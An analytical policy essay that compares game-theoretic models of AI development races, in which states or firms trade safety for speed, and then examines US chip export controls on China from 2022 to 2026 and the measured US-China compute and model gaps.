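*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the model that most later work builds on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

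When two teams can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just over Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, where s is the leader's safety, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to s = Δ/e, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. If Δ is at least e, the leader can be perfectly safe.

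With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance rises to 87.5%, and in an exact tie disaster is certain. Halving enmity to 0.4 eliminates the risk when the lead is 0.4.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the rivals know. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) treat the first model as a special case of their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two rivals with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between zero and a maximum.

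| What each rival knows | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 12% |
| Both capabilities | 59% | 24% |

Rivals that know neither their own capability nor each other's take the least risk, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. A rival that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When both capabilities are visible, the danger comes from rivals that can see they are closely matched. In the last column, letting rivals see each other's capabilities doubles the risk.

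### When a laggard waits and when it gambles

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave each team a single decision and assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) dropped both assumptions in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so the laggard may catch up with the leader or overtake it.

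Each state also decides whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. A state that goes ahead can use the most capable version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. An attempt may win the race, cause a disaster that ruins both states or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1.

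The table applies the model with values from one of the paper's charts. A state has a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. Using the most capable version it can build carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% for a version one level below. The laggard has only the weaker technology, which ends the race in 14% of attempts, through either victory or disaster. A laggard's attempt therefore has an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of victory. Once it catches up, it can use the weaker technology with a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of victory.

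| Enmity (e) | What the states do while one leads | Overall risk of disaster while one leads | Overall risk once the laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both wait for full mastery | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | The laggard waits, and the leader uses the weaker version | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | The laggard gambles, and the leader uses the weaker version | 41% | 6.8% |

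Where the model has several stable outcomes, these figures are for the least dangerous one, as in the authors' own analysis.

A simple rule approximates the laggard's choice. A laggard that would otherwise certainly lose gains from gambling when its enmity times its chance of settling the race exceeds the risk of disaster. Here, that requires 0.14e > 0.11, or an enmity above about 0.79. A slightly weaker laggard, whose attempts settle the race 11.5% of the time, would wait even at an enmity of 0.95. So a laggard far behind gives up, while a capable and hostile one cuts corners on safety. If the hostile laggard catches up, it can compete with less risk. Until then, the leader may also take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

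Stafford and colleagues compare the capable but frustrated laggard to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by cheating. The dangerous case depends on a government thinking that defeat is nearly as bad as a catastrophe that harms it too. At a moderate enmity of 0.5, catching up makes almost no difference in this example.

In other models, the risk is private. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the harm from skipping safety falls only on the developer that skips it. Stafford and colleagues report that their main results also hold with private risk, although neither state then needs to hurry to prevent the other's accident.

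*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave when risk is private. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but carried a risk that built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose the unsafe option. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind also mattered. This supports the idea of a frustrated laggard, but the participants faced much smaller stakes than governments do and had no advisers or voters.

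### How safety research can raise the risk

Making a technology safer can tempt states to use a version they would otherwise have avoided, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. The next table uses the values behind another of their charts, with an enmity of 0.3, faster learning, and one state ahead at the start of the race.

| Disaster risk from using the most capable version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
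|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use their most capable version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most capable version at once | 17% |
| 10% | Both use their most capable version at once | 11% |
| 6% | Both use their most capable version at once | 6% |

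In one paper's model, safety research that lowers the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely overall, because the states respond by taking more risks. Further progress then helps, because neither state can become any more reckless. This risk compensation is less of a worry between more hostile states, which may already be using their most dangerous version. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they can offer a large one, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

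The sudden jumps occur only if both governments know the risk exactly and respond to a change of a few percentage points. Real governments would probably respond more gradually, if at all. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research will reveal risks nobody had noticed, which might make states more cautious.

### Sharing technology instead of racing

A leader could try to persuade the laggard to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain inspired by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons. In the model, two states invest in basic AI knowledge, and any discovery might be "transformative AI", which gives its owner a lasting advantage and ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes failures that harm both states.

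Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks the bargain, both return to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives useful technology for free. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is testing new designs.

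The leader cannot simply pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and resume its research. Regular payments fail because the leader would eventually stop making them. While the laggard does no research, the leader moves further ahead each year, until the laggard could no longer win a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would return to the race shortly before the payments stopped. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal collapses. Sharing technology avoids this form of the commitment problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

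Payments still work in some versions of the model, especially if discoveries are rare. They are most likely to fail when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off.

The size of the gap determines whether both states want the bargain. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the stakes are high and basic AI is valuable enough that a laggard would keep racing however far behind it was. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard thinks it has a good chance of winning and refuses to stop racing. With a gap of three or more, the leader feels safe enough not to share. Both states prefer the bargain only at a gap of two. Lowering the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 makes the laggard willing to stop at any gap, but the leader then has too little to fear and will not share at all.

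A medium gap isn't always necessary. If basic AI brings only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, a leader may keep sharing with a distant laggard just to stop it from experimenting.

Stafford and Trager also examined what happens if the laggard can do research in secret or can't see what the leader has discovered. Some bargains fail in these cases, but others still work. For example, a laggard that expects transformative AI to take many years may prefer free technology to an expensive secret programme.

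The hardest practical problem is choosing what to share. The model assumes that shared knowledge is safe for the laggard to use and that the leader can count it in equal units. In practice, shared AI research might help the laggard in ways the leader did not intend, just as help with civilian reactors has sometimes brought states closer to building a nuclear bomb.

### Luck and secrecy

In the first model, the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the two performances are k1 and k2, the first state wins with probability

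e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety improves a competitor's odds of winning by a larger amount. The paper illustrates this with the history of the first atomic bomb. In 1939–1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the American government spent far more on the bomb and pressed ahead despite some physicists' fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry anyway.

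Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. If both states know each other's capabilities, they may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, or that they are close and cut more. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At low m, luck matters a lot, so even close rivals gain little from cutting corners.

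The Soviet Union tried to benefit from appearing far ahead. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check this claim and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case in which secrecy made a laggard reckless, since the United States thought it was behind. The case fits their model only loosely, because the risk in the model comes from unsafe development, while the main danger of the missile build-up was war.

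### When acceleration dominates

Some advocates of a faster race say restraint cannot work because each country gains by accelerating, no matter what the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows when this is true. In its model, two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If one or both accelerate, each loses c because of the added risk.

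Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. The table shows the expected payoffs, with the first country's listed first.

| Choices | Small shared loss (c = 10) | Large shared loss (c = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| First accelerates, second does not | 66, 34 | 51, 19 |
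| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 35, 35 |

When the loss is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is 25, a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too, but one that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate. Both outcomes are stable, so the countries need to coordinate and trust each other. The general condition for acceleration to dominate is

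(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Repetition can make caution stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country that breaks an agreement can accelerate for one round before its rival does the same, and AGI has a probability p of not arriving in that round. If ordinary returns along the way don't depend on the pace, breaking the agreement is worth 66(1 − p) + 50p, compared with 60 for keeping it, so the agreement holds if p is above 0.375. Faster detection shortens each round, so AGI is less likely to arrive before the rival can respond.

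Some models rule out restraint by how they define a country's interests. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. But this measure leaves out the direct harm from an AI disaster, which is the main reason a self-interested country might pause.

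In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds. They argue that advocates of racing exaggerate the value of winning and overlook that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If a rival would otherwise have been cautious, starting a race creates the threat it was meant to counter.

### The self-interested case for a moratorium

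In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping the race to superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. Each state in their model either races, which gives it a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing to a safe rival, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. C has no upper limit, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat.

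The table gives the value of C above which each state would pause if the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part. A lead of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing while its rival pauses.

| Decision | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any value |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
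| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

If C is 3, equal states can settle on either a joint pause or a race. If one state is ahead, it would pause whatever the other does, but the laggard would race to overtake it. If C is 5, a gap helps bring about a joint pause. Equal states might still race out of mistrust, but a leader that is ahead by 0.2 pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

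This is more consistent with the RAND model than it may seem. Both imply that acceleration dominates when the feared loss is small and that trust becomes decisive when the loss is larger. They differ mainly on how large governments think the loss would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as evidence that concern about losing control of AI is rising. These are better evidence of what experts and the public fear than of what a government would give up in a contest with a rival.

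A "pause" in this model is also milder than a permanent ban, because a state that pauses can still win the race, but more slowly and with complete safety. A moratorium that prevented anyone from winning would remove the benefits as well as the risks, and the thresholds above do not apply to it.

### Waiting for the laggard

Another model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), includes a leader that voluntarily slows down. Two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

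A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Racing speeds up a firm's progress by 1 − g compared with choosing safety, so when both firms race, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If the time-weighted average risk from racing is below this value, the firms race. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, which is roughly the growth a firm gives up by choosing safety alone, permanent racing is no longer stable. Between the two values, both racing and choosing safety are stable. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

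Under restraint, the leader may pause until the laggard catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety allows. The leader gives up its advantage because it expects the laggard to cooperate once they are level. If safety is too far behind, however, the leader may keep racing. Restraint can also fail if a firm hides new models long enough to build a large lead before its rival responds.

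In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyzed an earlier model in which firms that stop can't start again. They found that moderately faster monitoring can make cooperation harder, because each firm would rather see its rival stop first. Even faster monitoring weakens the temptation to wait.

A laggard can also catch up if everyone shares what they know. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal AI companies. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would stretch this to 69 months and lower the risk to about 4%. If every company published its findings immediately, all three would slow to that slower pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. One company slowing down alone would achieve much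 less. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from an outside scenario, so the differences between these cases matter more than the exact levels.

### What happens as the gap closes

The models make quite different predictions about a laggard that is catching up.

| Model | What happens as the laggard catches up | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Risk rises if capabilities are visible | Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the best performer always wins |
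| Stafford and colleagues | Risk falls if the laggard is capable and hostile, but can rise at lower enmity | Either state can cause a disaster, and more knowledge makes a given capability safer |
| Stafford and Trager | The leader becomes more willing to share and the laggard less willing to stop | The leader can share useful knowledge without giving up its lead |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Visible rivals take more risk, especially in decisive races | Luck limits what a state gains by cutting corners |
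| Abraham and colleagues | No prediction | The countries are equal from the start |
| Roussel and colleagues | The laggard becomes more willing to join a pause and the leader less willing | A state that pauses can still win |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both may slow down together once they are level | Each can see and answer the other's progress |
| Gan | If all findings are public, companies slow to the coordinated pace | Nobody can gain a private lead |

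Much of the disagreement about risk comes from different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, a laggard adds danger only when it is close enough to make the leader hurry. If the laggard can also cause a disaster, its own haste may be the larger danger. The second assumption seems more realistic for AI, since a developer behind the frontier could still release a system it does not control.

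How the laggard catches up also matters. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, greater knowledge brings both more capability and a better understanding of older versions of the technology. A state that steals a finished AI model might gain the capability without the understanding. Catching up that way could create the pressure of a close race without making the laggard any more careful.

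## Chip export controls and the gap between the United States and China, 2022–2026

In most models of technology races, the laggard catches up through its own research or by luck. The leader can also try to prevent this by withholding what the laggard needs. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls appeal to a state that fears a power shift because they require neither a war nor a promise from the rival. But if they succeed, China will be weaker than it expected to be, and a state whose prospects are getting worse has reason to act before its position declines further.

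### What the 2022 rules restricted

An AI developer needs data, skilled people, good methods and compute. Methods spread through published papers and people change jobs, but only a few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This makes chips a point of control for AI, much as uranium was for nuclear weapons in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are therefore about AI more than semiconductors. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites experts who think the number needed could reach millions by 2030.

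In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Three weeks later the government introduced export controls that required companies to get a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most powerful AI chips, equipment for making advanced chips or parts for supercomputers. The controls also covered many chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and they restricted Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips.

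An AI chip needed an export licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on an index of speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The index multiplied trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

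### Workarounds and new rules

In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-exchange part of the test, which stopped sales of the A800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the new rules as an effort to close loopholes in the old ones. In response, Nvidia made another chip for China, the H20, which was much slower but had enough fast memory to run trained models well. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of that kind of memory too.

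The Biden administration's last major chip export rule, issued in January 2025, extended license requirements to most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that companies had until May to comply with most of the rule. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.

President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. After meeting Xi Jinping in late 2025, he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far better chip than the H20. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and required the seller to show that American customers would not have to wait longer. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), Washington cleared about ten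 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each.

If all ten had bought their full allowance, China would have gained about 750,000 H200 chips. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

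Most of these chips never arrived. In July an American official said that very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Some got through later. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the allowance. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Beijing seems to have done more than Washington to keep the rest out.

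By then many Chinese developers were renting chips abroad instead. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, published guidance explaining that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China already needed a licence (BIS, 2026). But a Chinese company could still legally use chips that someone else owned. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign compute available to China this way at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for the year.

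On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close this route. A new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

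### Four ways to measure the gap

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%. The gap between their largest individual sites is even wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's biggest. They estimated how much power the buildings could use by counting cooling units in satellite photographs, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000), which is about 7% (range 3% to 12%) of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

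Chip quality and output together determine how much compute China can add without imports. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, with about a quarter as many chips (1.5 million against 5.9 million), each about a seventh as powerful on average. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100. Huawei also depends on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 contained circuits made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

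Huawei's chips are still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users is easier than training a leading model, which can require tens of thousands of chips to exchange data almost constantly. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs too. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a very large model on 50,000 of them, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is plausible.

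The gap in model performance is much smaller. Mahmood, a policy analyst who testified to Congress in April 2026, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In October 2026, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months, according to an account in The Information that Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would catch up in 2025, but China fell slightly short.

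China may be ahead in adoption in some markets. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that most leading Chinese developers publish details of their models and charge much less than American companies. On OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, Chinese models handled more text than any other country's this year. OpenRouter customers can easily switch to cheaper models, so their usage is weak evidence of which models banks, armies or governments rely on.

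### Why the measures disagree

A large gap in compute can produce only a short delay in models because both countries are advancing quickly. Suppose the compute used to train the best models grows fourfold each year in both countries, and better methods, which spread immediately, make each chip three times as productive each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A country with one-fifth of its rival's compute reaches any given level about eight months (ln 5 / ln 12 years) after its rival.

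| Leader's advantage in compute | Laggard's delay if only compute grows | Delay if better methods also spread at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 (national totals, 2025) | 14 months | 8 months |
| 14 to 1 (largest sites) | 23 months | 13 months |
| 25 to 1 (Nvidia's output against Huawei's) | 28 months | 16 months |

The growth rates are assumptions, but the delay in the first row is close to the seven months Epoch AI measured. The lower rows overstate the delay partly because Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips, which Huawei's output doesn't include.

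Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, shortens the delay further. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry. In an early example, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, data and algorithms. Distillation cannot transfer all of a leading model's abilities, so a distilled model may come closer to the leading model on tests than in difficult work.

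Compute also matters after training. A country with five times the chips can run far more copies of a model, for research, business or war, even if its rival's model is just as good. RAND argues that this makes total compute the more important American advantage. The effect on national power still depends on how widely people use AI, as Ding has argued.

The disagreement gives each side grounds for alarm. American officials who look at model tests see a rival only a few months behind and may conclude that any pause would lose the race. For Chinese officials, chip production shows a gap that may grow for years. Each side can also find reassurance. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A few months later, Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations, according to eWeek's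 *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

Many of those who publicize these figures have something to gain. Huawei wants customers and government support, Nvidia wants permission to sell, and American developers want protection from cheaper competitors. The controls also make accurate figures harder to obtain, because smugglers and companies that rent chips through intermediaries hide what they have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless sellers and data centres have to identify their customers. The November rule partly addresses this.

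### Do the controls buy time and leverage?

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports the controls on safety grounds, arguing that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks of AI and a stronger position in international negotiations. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also wants tighter controls. It warns that China could be close to the frontier in 2028 if the United States loosens them.

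There is good evidence that the controls reduced China's access to computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. After the November rule, the Chinese developer Moonshot, which had trained its Kimi K3 model largely with chips outside China, dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

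How much this delays China is less clear. At the growth rates in the table, halving China's compute would add only about three months to its delay. DeepSeek's researchers thought that ending distillation completely could widen the gap to nine months, an increase at least as large. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation more aggressively in September 2026, and their defences may matter as much as another round of chip rules. If AI speeds up research, three months will bring more progress than they did in 2023.

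Also, extra time reduces risk only if the leading country uses it for safety. A wider lead might make a future president feel safe enough to slow down, but Trump has treated the existing lead as a reason to postpone government review. Formal models give conflicting predictions about what the leader in a race would do.

One strong piece of evidence supports the claim about leverage. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that many industries need. The two governments then agreed to suspend these measures. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American measure until 9 November 2026. The United States can therefore trade export controls for concessions, but in this case it obtained access to minerals rather than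 limits on AI. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the US trade representative said that chip controls had not come up.

China also has leverage. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. When reporters asked Trump why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to the company, he suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

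Trading chips for restraint would also face a commitment problem. The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that July, and it could reverse itself on any later chip. A Chinese government that slowed its AI programme in return for chips would become more dependent on a supply that Washington could stop. Regular payments fail in Stafford and Trager's model for a similar reason. A large delivery at the start might be more credible, because chips that China already has would be harder to take back, but the United States would then have to trust China to keep its promise.

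### Do they speed up self-sufficiency and raise hostility?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Huawei's output of AI chips should nearly double in 2026, from about 800,000 to 1.5 million, and the Chinese government has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. But China had made self-reliance in chips a national goal by 2015, years before the controls.

Restricting chip sales probably helps China's chip industry, while restricting chipmaking equipment probably holds it back. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's best chips have to buy from Huawei, which gives it money and experience. But Huawei's suppliers can't make chips as good as Nvidia's without the best machines, and Epoch AI expects this to hold them back until at least the end of the decade. In principle, the United States could keep China dependent by selling it chips while withholding the machines,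 but this requires China to buy the chips, and it has refused most H200s. The refusal may mean that the earlier bans had already convinced Beijing not to rely on American supplies. If so, critics of the controls are right that the bans caused this shift, but loosening the controls now would not undo it.

According to a report that appears to come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, export controls shaped China's AI models without stopping them, because companies such as DeepSeek focused on getting more out of less compute. Those methods have helped make Chinese models cheap, and so easier to spread abroad. The report also concludes that China still could not have a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, memory, rented chips and copied capabilities.

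The evidence on hostility is mixed. China's rare-earth controls were partly a response to American restrictions, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) notes that the dispute over those minerals was still unresolved in November 2026. When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Yet the two presidents met three times in 2026, and they still discussed shared limits on AI three days after the November rule.

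The controls may weaken China's reasons for accepting limits. A country that buys chips from a rival risks losing that supply if it breaks an agreement with the rival. Once the rival has cut off the supply, the country has less to lose, and it may see any proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep it behind.

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that near-equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom in safety and ethics, so the United States should extend its lead as far as it can. This argument assumes that China's unwillingness to cooperate is fixed, but American policy may affect it. CNAS also rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks as only medium-low, but higher than in the other areas it examines. Seeking the largest possible lead might sacrifice that chance of cooperation.

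### Countries that depend on foreign AI

In 2025, countries other than the United States and China had a combined share of only about 10% of the world's AI cluster performance. Many of them want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the chips, data centres and models they rely on. Segal lists the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states among the middle powers that hope to build an advantage in some part of the industry.

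Their supply of chips depends on American rules that change often. In less than two years, the United States announced worldwide limits, abandoned them and then imposed new licence requirements on five countries because of what Chinese customers might do there. Malaysia, one of the five, said it would not let anyone use it to get around export controls, but it also wants data centre investment.

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut off access to AI models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

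For a foreign government, depending on AI models hosted by American companies is a more immediate risk than depending on chips. Chips keep working after their maker's country bans further sales, but access to a hosted model can end in a day. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and its terms do not show that Washington would use the same power against an ally in a dispute. But a hospital system or an army that had built its work around one of these models would have had no say in when access resumed.

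The episode is a stronger argument for having a substitute ready than for a national programme to build the most advanced models. Few countries could afford such a programme. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years. Most national programmes would also run on Nvidia chips, so they would replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips.

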